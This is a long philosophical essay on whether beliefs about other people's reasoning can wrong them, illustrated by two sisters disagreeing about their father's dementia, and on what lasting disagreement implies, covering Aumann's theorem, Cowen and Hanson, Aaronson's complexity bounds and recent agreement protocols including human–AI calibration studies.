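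We can explain what is wrong with an inaccurate inference or an unfair demand without appealing to respect. If the bills and the pan are poor evidence of what Ruth believes, her sister should drop the conclusion whether or not it insults Ruth. The objection that the inference is disrespectful adds something only if a belief about a person can wrong her in some further way.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

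*How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (Marušić and White 2018) begins with two reasons to think that beliefs can't wrong people. First, whether a belief would insult someone has no bearing on whether it is true, so the insult seems to be the wrong kind of reason for giving the belief up. Second, if a belief wrongs someone only when the evidence doesn't support it, then we should reject it because of the evidence, and the moral objection adds nothing.

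Their solution relies on a distinction the British philosopher P. F. Strawson drew in his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. When we take the participant stance towards someone, we expect her to show us a certain regard, and we feel resentment or gratitude depending on whether she does. When we take the objective stance, we see her as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson thought we can talk and even negotiate with a person we see in a wholly objective way, but we can't reason with her.

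Marušić and White illustrate this with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge's fiancé, Dickie, has disappeared. In Tom Ripley's room, she finds a ring she gave Dickie, and she shows it to his father, Herbert, as evidence of foul play. He replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." The philosopher Miranda Fricker had used the scene as an example of injustice, arguing that prejudice made Herbert give Marge less credibility than his evidence supported.

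Marušić and White think that this misses the main problem. They imagine that Alfred sees Betty wearing a genuine Rolex. Out of contempt for people like her, he ignores the signs that it is real and concludes that it is a fake. His contempt is offensive, but it isn't clear that his mistake about the watch is a further wrong to Betty. Marge, unlike Betty, was offering reasons. Herbert didn't answer them but explained why a woman would have such suspicions. Marušić and White hold that people who reason together must either answer one another's reasons or accept them. They call this mutual answerability, and Herbert denied it to Marge.

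To deal with the two puzzles, they borrow an idea from the philosopher Tyler Burge. He argued that we are entitled to accept what another rational being tells us without first collecting evidence that she is reliable, unless we have a special reason for doubt. Suppose someone's partner has betrayed their trust and promises never to do it again. That person could believe the partner, or could treat the promise as one more piece of evidence and estimate a 60 per cent chance that the partner will keep it. If both are sound ways of forming a belief, one can be morally better than the other without anyone having to reason badly.

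This account fits Ruth's case even though her sister doesn't treat her as a thing to be managed and, if anything, credits her with better reasoning than she is capable of. Her sister takes "I'm not sure" as a sign that Ruth is hiding something, so a conversation about their father turns into one about Ruth's honesty. Ruth can't explain why she doubts that he is ill, because her sister has decided that Ruth has no doubts. By overestimating Ruth's reasoning, her sister has stopped reasoning with her, much as Herbert refused to reason with Marge because he thought too little of hers.

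In *Wronging in Believing*, Crawford doubts that the two stances explain such wrongs in general. She discusses a case based on an experience of the historian John Hope Franklin. John is one of the first Black members of an exclusive club. Agnes, a white member, wants her coat and assumes he is an attendant. Agnes has made a prediction about him from his race, but she would resent it if he were rude to her, so she hasn't left the participant stance. Looking past a person's own account of herself can also help her. When a first-year graduate student keeps belittling her own work, her adviser may attribute this to imposter syndrome, and this may help the student understand herself better.

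Crawford proposes that a belief wrongs someone when we can't justify to that person the principle behind the inference. She adapts this test from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who compares the objections that different people could raise to a principle. Agnes's principle lets her conclude that a particular Black man is an attendant because most Black men at the club are. If people generally reasoned this way, someone in John's position would lose recognition and opportunities, and the habit would reinforce racist stereotypes. A stricter principle would require Agnes to look a little longer before concluding anything, and Franklin himself pointed out that all the attendants were in uniform.

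We can apply the same test to Ruth's sister. Her principle is that we may believe someone has drawn a conclusion if their evidence supports it, even if they deny it. Everyone who forgets or overlooks things has a strong objection to this, because any oversight could get them accused of lying, and a denial would be no defence. However, a principle that we must always accept denials would protect liars, and the landlord's tenants could object to it. A reasonable compromise would let us reject a denial only after hearing the person out and considering what someone with ordinary limits would have noticed, and the sister would lose little by following it.

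Crawford's test doesn't always give a clear answer. In a much-discussed case, a man with a long history of alcohol addiction has been sober for months. A colleague spills wine on his sleeve, and at home his partner notices the stain and concludes that he is drinking again. He can object that she has given a stain more weight than months of effort, but she can reply that she has lived through his relapses and that noticing small signs is how she knows when he needs help. Crawford thinks we would have to know more about the couple to decide.

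In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre use the same case to argue that no belief in itself wrongs anyone. Suppose the partner doesn't quite conclude that the man is drinking, but her confidence that he is rises from 10 to 80 per cent. He would feel much the same resentment. Some philosophers explain the wrong by saying that people need stronger evidence for a belief when more is at stake morally. But it is hard to see how high stakes could require her to leave her confidence unchanged when she has relevant new evidence.

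Other philosophers accept that morality can forbid a belief that the evidence supports. Enoch and Spectre reply that the partner would then have to think something like "The evidence shows that he has been drinking, but I believe he hasn't, because our relationship matters." This thought is barely coherent and would be little comfort to him. He probably wants her to examine the evidence and see that he is sober. If the evidence points the other way, he wishes it were different. Enoch and Spectre compare this with wanting someone to find us attractive. A person who doesn't can hurt us deeply, but does nothing wrong.

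They admit that their conclusion is counterintuitive and explain the contrary intuition by pointing to duties related to the belief. The partner may owe it to the man to listen to his explanation and look for more evidence before she makes up her mind. If she doesn't, she has wronged him by what she did or failed to do, and it is natural to describe this as a wrong in the belief.

For Ruth's sister, the three accounts lead to much the same advice, which is to listen before deciding. They also nearly agree when there is strong evidence that Ruth is lying. Suppose the sister listens, then finds a message from Ruth telling a friend last month that their father's memory was clearly going and that she was keeping it from the family. Enoch and Spectre would say that the sister's belief doesn't wrong Ruth. Marušić and White's entitlement to accept what people say would no longer apply, because the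 message is a special reason for doubt. And Ruth would struggle to find a reasonable objection to a principle that allowed the inference, since it is hard to see what else her sister could honestly believe. In the original case, Ruth can fairly resent that her sister had only the bills, the pan and the repeated story, and reached a verdict without hearing what Ruth made of them.

### Explaining a belief by bias

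Suppose the sister accepts all this and says, "I know you're not lying. You're exhausted, and you can't bear to see what's happening to him." This is kinder than calling Ruth a liar, and it may be closer to the truth. But suppose Ruth is unsure because their father recognised an old friend last week and chatted with him for an hour. Then her sister has treated a reasoned doubt as a symptom of exhaustion and distress, which is close to what Herbert did to Marge. An appeal to human limits can therefore be disrespectful too.

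*Please Keep Your Charity out of My Agency* (2022) argues that explaining people's words by causes such as tiredness or fear can be paternalistic, even when the explanation puts them in a better light. We should take what people say as an expression of what they think unless we have good reason to believe that something is distorting their judgement. Under this rule, the sister would need some sign that tiredness had affected what Ruth thinks about their father. Knowing that tired people sometimes miss things would not be enough.

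McCormick defends a larger role for the objective stance. She takes an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, whose wife snaps at him about how slowly the jasmine vines he is tending are growing, though she praised them last week. Schroeder thinks he can reasonably wonder whether she has had a bad afternoon at work. McCormick goes further and says that insisting she justify her complaint would be a kind of disrespect, because he would be failing to see the state she was in. The 2022 chapter's rule could allow this, since last week's praise is some evidence that the complaint isn't really about the vines. But it wouldn't allow him to explain every complaint by her mood, and Schroeder agrees that doing so would be a sign that something was wrong with the marriage.

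McCormick is mainly concerned with how to talk to people whose beliefs are plainly false, such as a friend who has lost his job, spent months alone online and adopted the QAnon conspiracy theory. She recommends listening to find out what attracted him to it, without pretending that he might be right. The journalist Stuart Thompson spent weeks listening to an audio chat among QAnon believers and heard them talk about struggling to afford health insurance and being ashamed of needing government assistance. McCormick argues that these causal explanations made the believers seem more human. She adds that we can mix the two stances, as when we comfort an angry friend without accepting that the anger makes sense.

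The philosopher Jeremy Fantl objects that such conversations tend to be insincere, because the listener has to appear more open-minded than she is. McCormick replies that we can keep some of our thoughts to ourselves without deceiving anyone. This is convincing when a friend is upset, but less so when a listener plans from the start to change someone's mind and lets him believe they are exploring a question together. McCormick also limits her approach to false beliefs that the believer could discover to be false from readily available evidence. Ruth's doubt is nothing like such a belief, but her sister may be tempted to treat it as one just because she herself feels sure.

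Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, argues that there is often no entirely respectful way to change someone's mind. He is interested in beliefs with two features. People hold on to them largely for personal reasons that have nothing to do with truth, such as staying close to their friends. They or their friends also see these beliefs as proof that they are good at weighing evidence. Marshall thinks that many political beliefs are like this, and that anyone who wants to change one has three options:

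- She can ignore the personal reasons and simply argue. This is insensitive, because she may damage something the other person depends on.
- She can mention them openly, for instance by saying, "You only believe in climate change to fit in with your intellectual friends." This is uncivil, because it attacks the other person's standing as a thinker.
- She can take them into account without saying so, which is manipulative.

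Marshall's example of manipulation is a method that the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested on American voters. In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and to compare it with what transgender people go through. The canvassers listened without criticising, but aimed to get voters to state conclusions that went against their earlier attitudes. The method shifted opinion by several percentage points for several months. Marshall objects that the canvassers seemed open-minded when they weren't, and didn't disclose the psychological training behind their questions. Critics often make a similar complaint about nudges.

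Marshall argues only for a presumption against persuading people, which other considerations can outweigh or remove, and he thinks that reducing prejudice may well justify the canvassers' method. Even so, his standard is demanding. John Stuart Mill, by contrast, counted reasoning with people and persuading them among the acceptable ways to influence what they do, as Cholbi (2016) notes. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, is closer to Marshall but criticizes giving reasons only in some cases, such as when it stems from distrust of the other person's ability to decide and intrudes on her decision.

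If nearly every way of challenging a cherished belief is somewhat disrespectful, calling a challenge disrespectful doesn't settle whether we should make it. Ruth may be clinging to the belief that her father is well because it spares her grief and a hard decision. But he could set fire to his house, which is a good reason to challenge her belief. Marshall also thinks that people can point out each other's illusions without being uncivil when they trust each other and have done so before. Sisters may have that kind of relationship, unless they have already damaged it by calling each other liars.

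### How good is the evidence of bias?

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what people tell us by attributing biases to them. He asks how often this can help us rationally keep a belief when others disagree. One difficulty, as "Including Ourselves" suggests, is that if a bias is common enough for Ruth's sister to expect it in Ruth, she should also expect it in herself. Even if Ruth is reluctant to see that their father is ill, her sister may also be reluctant to admit that she jumped to a conclusion.

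People are also inclined to underrate one another. *The Paradox of Helping*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes an experiment in which participants considered six policies, each with a paternalistic version. On average, they chose the paternalistic version 28 per cent of the time for themselves, 38 per cent for another employee and 65 per cent for a child. They also believed that they were more capable than the average employee. This is a reason to check, when we charge someone with bias, whether we would accept the same charge against ourselves on the same evidence, though it doesn't show that any particular charge is false.

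*In Defense of Bias* (2025) argues that "biased knowing" is possible, in which a person is biased towards a belief and still knows that it is true. Its example is our knowledge that sceptical hypotheses, such as the idea that the whole world is an illusion, are false. If this is right, the sister can't conclude that Ruth is wrong about their father just because Ruth is biased by wanting him to be well.

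The case for debunking some political beliefs is better. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi discusses beliefs that other people watch closely, but where being wrong has almost no consequences for the people who hold them. A voter who is mistaken about a tax policy will hardly ever change the result of an election, but she may lose friends if she disagrees with them about it. Joshi adds that people who know more about politics seem to reason about it in a more biased way. This argument is less insulting than Herbert's remark because it applies to everyone in the same situation, including the person who makes it. It gives us a reason to be less confident of such beliefs, but we can't tell from it whether a particular voter holds hers because of her friends or because she has studied the policy.

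### Epistemic empathy

A person may reason well from what she has noticed and whom she trusts, and still make an honest mistake. The philosopher Kevin Dorst uses "epistemic empathy" to mean the ability to be convinced that someone is wrong while accepting that she may have reasonable grounds for her view. On his blog, Dorst argues that people are losing this ability, and notes that words such as "crazy" and "stupid" have become more common in descriptions of others. He thinks popular accounts of research on heuristics and biases contributed to this, although he admits that the causes are nearly impossible to establish.

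Dorst's *In Defense of Epistemic Empathy* examines the usual reasons for calling opponents irrational. One is that their views are absurd. Dorst replies that careful thinkers often reach absurd-sounding conclusions. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, believed there are talking donkeys, because he thought every possible world is as real as ours.

Hardly anyone can personally check the safety of a vaccine or the conduct of an election, so political questions are harder than people suggest when they say their opponents are ignoring easy answers. We rely on sources we have learned to trust over a lifetime, and our opponents have learned to trust different ones. Dorst asks us to imagine that all our friends and colleagues suddenly began to doubt the news organisations and scientific bodies we rely on. We would probably soon doubt them too.

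People also complain that their opponents can't give good reasons when asked. In reply, Dorst asks us to imagine having five minutes to explain to a taxi driver why we believe that humans are changing the climate. The driver is curious but unconvinced, follows different media and distrusts powerful institutions. Most of us would do badly, and he might conclude that we had no good reasons. Likewise, if Ruth stumbles when her sister demands an explanation on the spot, she may still have reasons that she can't immediately put into words.

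A reader of the blog asked whether it might be more charitable to think that Donald Trump's supporters had been duped than that they understood what he was doing and supported it. Thagard and Nisbett noticed the same trade-off, in which thinking better of people's reasoning can mean thinking worse of their motives. Dorst's point about trust offers a way to avoid this trade-off, because people who rely on different sources may be neither stupid nor malicious.

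His arguments show that we shouldn't assume irrationality explains a disagreement, but not that people usually form their views reasonably. The doctors who misjudged the mammogram, for example, had all the figures in front of them. Epistemic empathy can also become another inference from a rational standard. If the sister assumes that Ruth has responded sensibly to everything she has seen, she may conclude that Ruth must have strong evidence that their father is well. But Ruth may have no such evidence and may just not have put the signs together.

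### Asking instead of inferring

The sister could ask, "What did you make of the pan?" Ruth might say she thought their father had fallen asleep, and that he seemed fine with his old friend last week. The sister now knows much more about what Ruth thinks, and she can answer Ruth's reason by pointing out that people in the early stages of dementia often still recognise old friends. They are talking about their father again, and if Ruth changes her mind, it will be because of something she has learned about him.

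Asking someone what they believe removes the disrespect only if the answer can make a difference. "Are you seriously telling me you didn't notice?" is an accusation, and Ruth will hear it as one. Her sister can be certain that their father is ill, but she has to be willing to find out that Ruth is unsure.

Asking someone about a belief can also change it. If the sister lists the bills, the pan and the repeated story, Ruth may put them together for the first time. This is fine if the sister wants them to agree on what to do next, but less helpful if she wants to know whether Ruth was hiding something last month, because Ruth's answer will show what she thinks now. People are also unreliable about why they believe things. Marshall cites studies in which people made up respectable reasons for their beliefs, so Ruth may be right that she is unsure but mistaken about why.

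Asking the landlord is fair but not enough, because he has a strong motive to say that he didn't understand the report. As with Ruth, his other actions are better evidence. Investigators can check whether he phoned the engineer, ordered a new boiler or moved his own family out of the building. Nobody can question the dead, or talk to every voter who supported a tax freeze. In those cases, the respectful course is to allow for oversight and honest error, and to say that the conclusion is a guess.

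Sometimes it is kinder not to ask. Schroeder's wife may not want to defend her opinion of the jasmine at the end of a bad day. Questioning can also go on too long, and Enoch and Spectre suggest that we may owe it to people to stop looking for evidence once they have given us their word. If Ruth has explained why she is unsure, and her sister's only evidence is still the bills, the pan and the repeated story, asking again will mainly show Ruth that her sister doesn't believe her.

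## Does lasting disagreement show that someone is irrational or dishonest?

Suppose the sisters have heard each other out, and Ruth is still unsure whether their father is ill, while her sister is still certain that he is. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same degrees of belief cannot agree to disagree, though most people would say the sisters can. Some economists have concluded from his proof that when people go on disagreeing, at least one of them is irrational or dishonest.

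### Aumann's theorem

The theorem applies to two people who follow Bayes' rule and have a common prior, meaning they would hold the same degrees of belief if they had the same information. If their current degrees of belief in a claim are common knowledge, those degrees are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

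Suppose a host draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and cards 1 and 4 win a prize. He tells Anna whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). He tells Ben only whether it is card 4. Each knows what kind of hint the other has received. The host has drawn card 1. Anna and Ben take turns saying how probable a win is.

1. Anna knows that the card is 1 or 2, so she says 1/2. She would have said the same about 3 or 4, so Ben learns nothing.
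2. Ben knows that the card is 1, 2 or 3, and only one of these wins. He says 1/3. Anna learns that the card isn't 4, which she already knew.
3. Anna says 1/2 again. If the card were 3, she would now know it, because it would be high and not 4, and she would have said 0. So Ben can rule out card 3.
4. Ben says 1/2.

The table shows what they would say for each card. The last row gives the average squared gap between each figure and the truth, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0.

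| Card | Anna, first | Ben, first | Anna, second | Ben, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wins) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (wins) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared error | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

After step 2, Anna and Ben had both heard two different figures, but they were not yet agreeing to disagree, because Ben didn't know whether Anna would stay at 1/2 or drop to 0. By the end, it is common knowledge that the card is 1 or 2. Anna says 1/2 whichever card it is, so 1/2 must also be the right figure for someone who knows only that the card is 1 or 2. The same is true of Ben's figure. With a common prior, only one figure is right for someone with that information, so Anna and Ben have to agree.

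Ideal reasoners can't even predict the direction in which they will differ. After step 2, Ben thinks cards 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, so he expects Anna to say 1/2, 1/2 or 0, which average to his own figure of 1/3. In an example from *The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks the chance is 90 per cent. If both are ideal reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next figure to be 90 per cent on average, though we might expect him to go up only to 10 or 15 per cent, out of politeness.

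### The charge of dishonesty

In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson applied the theorem to ordinary disputes. In their example, John and Mary look out of different windows and see the same car speed away. John thinks the car is six years old, and Mary thinks it is three. If Mary believes that John would agree with her once he had her information, she should treat his estimate as a sign that he saw something she missed. She has no reason to trust her own glimpse more just because it was hers. If her eyesight is better than his, both should give her estimate more weight, and they should still reach the same answer.

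Real people don't do this. Mary can usually predict that John's next estimate will still be above three years, and Cowen and Hanson report that people in laboratory experiments behave the same way. They doubt that people are lying, because most of us feel that we believe what we say in an argument. They also doubt that ignorance of the theorem explains the disagreement, because academics who know it still disagree, even with one another.

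That leaves the priors. Cowen and Hanson suggest that people start out believing that they reason better than others. Chance influences, such as someone's mood when she first hears about a topic, then give people different opinions, and each person trusts her own. In one survey they cite, 94 per cent of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, which could be true if a few professors were terrible. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field, and they could not all be right.

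Cowen and Hanson ask whether people accept such priors in others, and conclude that they don't. They leave open whether the priors are irrational. We criticise a school administrator who favours his own son for an award, and a manager who gives himself the most important sales presentation. If we favour our own judgement without good evidence that it is better, we break a rule that we apply to everyone else. Cowen and Hanson call this "dishonest". Their use of the word includes self-deception, so a person can be dishonest in this sense while sincerely believing everything she says.

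Cowen and Hanson also estimated how many people avoid this fault. If one in ten thousand of the world's two billion talkative adults did, and each adult had a hundred long conversations with random others, about a thousand pairs of these people should have met, recognised each other and stopped disagreeing about anything that depends on who reasons better. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pairs, apart from possible cases of cult members or devoted fans. They concluded that such people are extremely rare or can't recognise one another, and that none of us has much reason to think we are among them.

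The argument's weak point is its comparison with favouritism. We criticise the administrator because he has something to gain, which doesn't mean we object whenever someone trusts her own reasoning. People can also disagree because they rely on different sources, as Dorst argued. Cowen and Hanson could reply that preferring one's own sources is also a way of favouring oneself. Sometimes it is, but a person may prefer a newspaper because she has checked it against her own experience for twenty years. The argument also can't justify accusing only one's opponent, because, like Ballantyne's point about common biases, it applies to the accuser as well.

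### People who can't do the calculation

One objection is that real people can't reason like Anna and Ben, who had only four cards to think about. If describing a situation takes 10,000 yes-or-no facts, an ideal reasoner needs a probability for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations and must update them all whenever she learns something new. Ruth can't do this, so perhaps the theorem doesn't apply to her.

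Cowen and Hanson reply that bias and limited ability don't make the theorem irrelevant. They imagine a company whose staff are irrational but whose chief executive corrects for their biases before announcing anything. Her corrections will often be wrong, but she has no reason to agree to disagree with the head of another company run the same way. John could likewise treat his first impressions as reports from unreliable staff. If he worries that his mood affected his estimate, he has an extra reason to listen to Mary, who was probably in a different mood.

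Hanson gave a more general reply in his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*. He described "Bayesian wannabes", people who would follow Bayes' rule if they could do the calculations. A wannabe's estimate is what an ideal reasoner would estimate from the same information, plus an error. The error can vary between situations, and Hanson assumes almost nothing about how wannabes think.

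Suppose it is common knowledge that John's estimate of the car's age is three years higher than Mary's. Consider all the situations in which this would be common knowledge. Averaged over them, the ideal estimate from John's information equals the ideal estimate from Mary's, for the same reason that Anna and Ben had to agree. The three years must therefore come from their errors:

John's average error − Mary's average error = 3 years

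If Mary thinks her own errors average zero, she has to believe that John's estimates are three years too high on average. John will deny this if he thinks his own errors average zero. So they disagree about John's average error as well as about the car.

Hanson's full theorem also covers people who are only nearly sure that they disagree. It assumes that they have a common prior, both think themselves unbiased on average, and see some of the simple consequences. The published version, *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), states that such people can agree to disagree about a fact only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

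What John and Mary saw through the window is irrelevant to this second disagreement. An average error covers every situation of a certain kind, so in principle anyone could calculate it without knowing which one is actual. Hanson compares the disagreement to a dispute between two people who knowingly use different approximations of pi. He concludes that lasting disagreements come from different priors or calculations, not from different information alone.

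This is a good reply to someone who thinks that limited ability makes it easy to agree to disagree. If Mary wants to keep her estimate, she has to say that John's judgement is worse than he thinks, not just that she saw something he didn't. But the theorem doesn't show that she would be irrational to say so. Hanson says it is unclear whether disagreeing about a calculation can be rational, and working out John's average error exactly would be extremely difficult. Mary's limits still matter because they affect how well she can judge John and herself.

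In *A Model Disagreement*, Hanson later calculated how much weight error-prone people should give one another's estimates. In his model, two people take turns estimating a quantity. Each gets a new clue before every estimate, makes random mistakes in thinking about it, and remembers only the last estimate each person made. The table gives the best weights when both are equally well informed and equally prone to error.

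| New information per turn | Thinking errors per turn | Weight on own last estimate | Weight on the other's last estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A person who never makes mistakes should ignore her own last estimate, because the other person has already taken it into account. If both make mistakes, she should still rely on it somewhat, but never more than on the other person's estimate. That limit no longer holds if she thinks more clearly than the other person. When the other person's errors have four times the variance of hers, she should give her own last estimate a weight of 0.67 and the other's 0.32. Stubbornness can therefore be reasonable, but only for someone with good grounds for thinking that she is the clearer thinker.

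### How long would they have to talk?

Perhaps two people would agree in the end but don't live long enough to get there. Aaronson expected to find this when he began studying the problem, but proved something close to the opposite. If two ideal reasoners with a common prior take turns to state their estimates, they will probably be close together after a number of messages of the order of

1 / (δ × ε²)

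Here ε is the largest gap they are willing to accept, and δ is the chance that the gap will still be larger than ε. For a gap of 10 percentage points and a 10 per cent chance of failure, this is about a thousand messages. For 1 point and 1 per cent, it is about a million. The number doesn't depend on how much either person knows, and the messages can be as short as two bits each.

The last row of the card table shows why there is a limit. When a speaker's figure differs from the one she has just heard, the average squared error falls by the average squared difference between the two figures. Ben's first answer, for example, cut it from 0.250 to 0.167. The error can't be more than 1 at the start or less than 0 at the end, so large differences can't keep occurring. As *Agreeing to disagree politically* points out, this limit assumes that the speakers get new information only from the conversation.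 If Ruth finds another unpaid bill halfway through, the limit may no longer hold.

Aaronson's computationally limited reasoners estimate probabilities by imagining random situations that fit what they know, which leaves small errors. When an estimate is near the border between two possible messages, a small error can change which one a reasoner sends, so the reasoners add random noise to every message to hide the errors. Even an observer with unlimited computing power who saw the whole conversation and knew everything both reasoners knew could not tell them from ideal reasoners.

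The time they need is again independent of how much they know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when δ and ε are both 0.1. Aaronson admits this is not practical. They also have to start with a common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) examines limited humans and AI systems that must first construct one, and its bound on the time this takes is also exponential.

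Aaronson concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. His argument is convincing about the amount of communication needed, since two people could exchange a thousand short messages in a few days, but much less convincing about the calculations, because no one could carry out his procedure. People who fail to agree for this reason have the same excuse as anyone else who falls short of an ideal standard because it requires an impossible calculation.

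### Agreement without ideal reasoners

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) avoids the impossible calculation by requiring only that people's stated probabilities have the right kind of track record. It does not assume a common prior.

A forecaster is calibrated if the things she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Collina and colleagues use a somewhat stronger condition, conversation calibration. Suppose a doctor and a computer model assess a new patient every day. The model was trained on data from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can see how a patient reacts to touch. They take turns estimating how likely the patient is to have a certain disease until their estimates are close enough, and the correct diagnosis becomes known later. The doctor is conversation-calibrated if about 70 per cent of patients had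 the disease on the days when the model's estimate was 40 per cent and the doctor's next estimate was 70, and if the same is true for every other pair of estimates at every stage of the conversation.

If both are conversation-calibrated, then over enough days their figures come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This is essentially Aaronson's bound, and in both cases it holds because each large gap between their figures means an improvement in accuracy. On the days when they agree, their final figures are also more accurate on average than the first figures of either. A similar result holds if a doctor names the treatment she thinks best instead of giving percentages.

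Ideal Bayesians with a correct prior meet this condition automatically, but Collina and colleagues give an efficient procedure that turns any predictive model into one that approximately meets it, whoever the other party is. This answers the objection that only an ideal reasoner could satisfy the conditions for agreement.

However, people can agree without using everything they know. In an example adapted from *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), someone tosses two coins, shows one to Alice and the other to Bob, and asks how likely it is that the coins match. Both immediately agree on 50 per cent, though they would know the answer if they told each other what they had seen. The paper proves that the parties can avoid such failures if, roughly, whenever their combined information would help them predict, at least one of them can do slightly better than a constant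 guess using only their own information. The coin example doesn't meet this condition, because seeing only one coin doesn't help predict whether the two match.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that when people exchange only their preferred actions, the benefit of reaching agreement can shrink exponentially as the amount they would need to communicate grows. Two sisters who quickly agree about their father may therefore have missed something they could have worked out by describing what each of them saw.

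It is also unclear whether people meet even the weaker conditions. Much of the recent evidence comes from experiments in which they receive advice from an AI system:

- In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people gradually learned how far to believe an AI's statements of confidence, even when the researchers had distorted or reversed them.
- *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that people who received feedback learned how much to trust the assistant. Its authors weren't sure that this would carry over to politics or ethics, where people's views are part of their identity.
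- In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), telling people more about an AI's accuracy made no meaningful difference to how they changed their minds overall.
- In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people got 55 per cent of questions right by themselves, and a language model got 75 per cent right. After discussing the questions with the model, people got 71 per cent right. They had learned a good deal, but would have done better to copy the model's answers.

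AI systems don't automatically meet the conditions either. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, had pairs of language models solve a maze when each model could see only part of it. When the models stated probabilities for each move, they often did no better than when they just named a move. They did better after the researchers corrected the probabilities for bias.

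People can learn to use someone else's judgement when they make many similar predictions and soon find out who was right. Political arguments rarely allow this, because nobody sees what would have happened under the policy that lost. Ruth and her sister have only one father, so they don't have a long series of similar cases to learn from either. A single lasting disagreement between them is consistent with conversation calibration, which applies to a whole series of cases and allows for failures in some of them.

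### Different priors, and doubts about each other

All the results about a single conversation assume a common prior. Subjective Bayesians don't require one, so on their view a lasting disagreement doesn't have to mean that anyone is irrational or dishonest.

Aaronson finds differing priors an unsatisfying explanation for lasting disagreement. If two people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, perhaps their friends or their kindergarten teachers. Before that, their priors were the same, so the difference comes from experience, which they could talk about. If we go back far enough, only genes are left to explain it. Cowen and Hanson point out that people have opinions on far more topics than DNA could encode. And if someone would have held the opposite opinion with different genes, she may wonder why she should trust the one she has.

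This argument treats every influence as a piece of evidence. But a teacher can also change how a child weighs evidence, and no rule of reasoning settles how the child should have responded. The argument does show that a person's prior is partly a matter of luck. That is a reason for her to be less confident, but it doesn't determine which prior she should adopt instead. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses a similar complaint by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Hanson had argued that our priors should fit our beliefs about how we got them, and Dai objected that this gives no guidance to someone whose prior doesn't fit.

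In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman shows that Aumann's proof also requires the common prior to be common knowledge. In one of his examples, someone rolls a die, and two people, Eve and Otto, ask whether the number is even. Eve learns which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 contains the number. Each pair has one even number, and she initially considers all six numbers equally likely, so she always gives a probability of 1/2. Otto learns only whether the number is at most 3.

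If the number is 1, 2 or 3, Otto also considers all six numbers equally likely, and says the probability of an even number is 1/3. If it is 4, 5 or 6, he has a different prior, on which 5 is four times as likely as any other number. He then gives 4, 5 and 6 probabilities of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, so he again says 1/3.

Suppose the number is 1. Eve and Otto have the same prior, and both update correctly. It is common knowledge that she says 1/2 and he says 1/3, yet neither has any reason to change their answer, because each would give the same answer whatever the number was. The theorem doesn't apply because they don't have common knowledge that their priors match. Otto thinks the number might be 3. If it were, Eve would think it might be 4, and that Otto might therefore have the other prior.

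Otto's changing prior is artificial, but the assumption it breaks is also doubtful in real life. Ruth and her sister may weigh evidence in exactly the same way without being sure that they do. Cowen and Hanson answer some doubts of this kind by arguing that if Mary thinks there is only a small chance that John is joking or has misheard her, this can justify only a small difference between their estimates. But during an argument people often think, sometimes correctly, that there is a large chance the other person isn't listening.

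If two people knowingly go on disagreeing, at least one condition of Aumann's theorem has failed, but the theorem doesn't show which one. One of them might be dishonest or irrational, but they might also have different priors or know too little about each other's beliefs.

### Is disagreement disrespect?

Hanson is credited with the slogan "disagreement is disrespect". His colleague Bryan Caplan defended it in *Irrational and Negligent* (2018), arguing that anyone who held another thinker in the highest esteem would trust that thinker's judgement over her own. Caplan thinks his opponents are irrational, because they exaggerate, let their emotions sway them and don't bet on their beliefs. He also thinks they are negligent, because it doesn't take a genius to know better. He doesn't think they are stupid or evil, and says that some, such as the economist Paul Krugman, are clearly smarter than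 he is.

Caplan had earlier proposed a useful test in a 2008 Econlib post. He asks an opponent what Caplan would conclude if he had seen and read everything the opponent has. The opponent rarely answers, "You'd agree with me." This fits Hanson's claim that lasting disagreements aren't fundamentally about information. If an opponent does give that answer and Caplan trusts him, Caplan has a reason to change his mind immediately.

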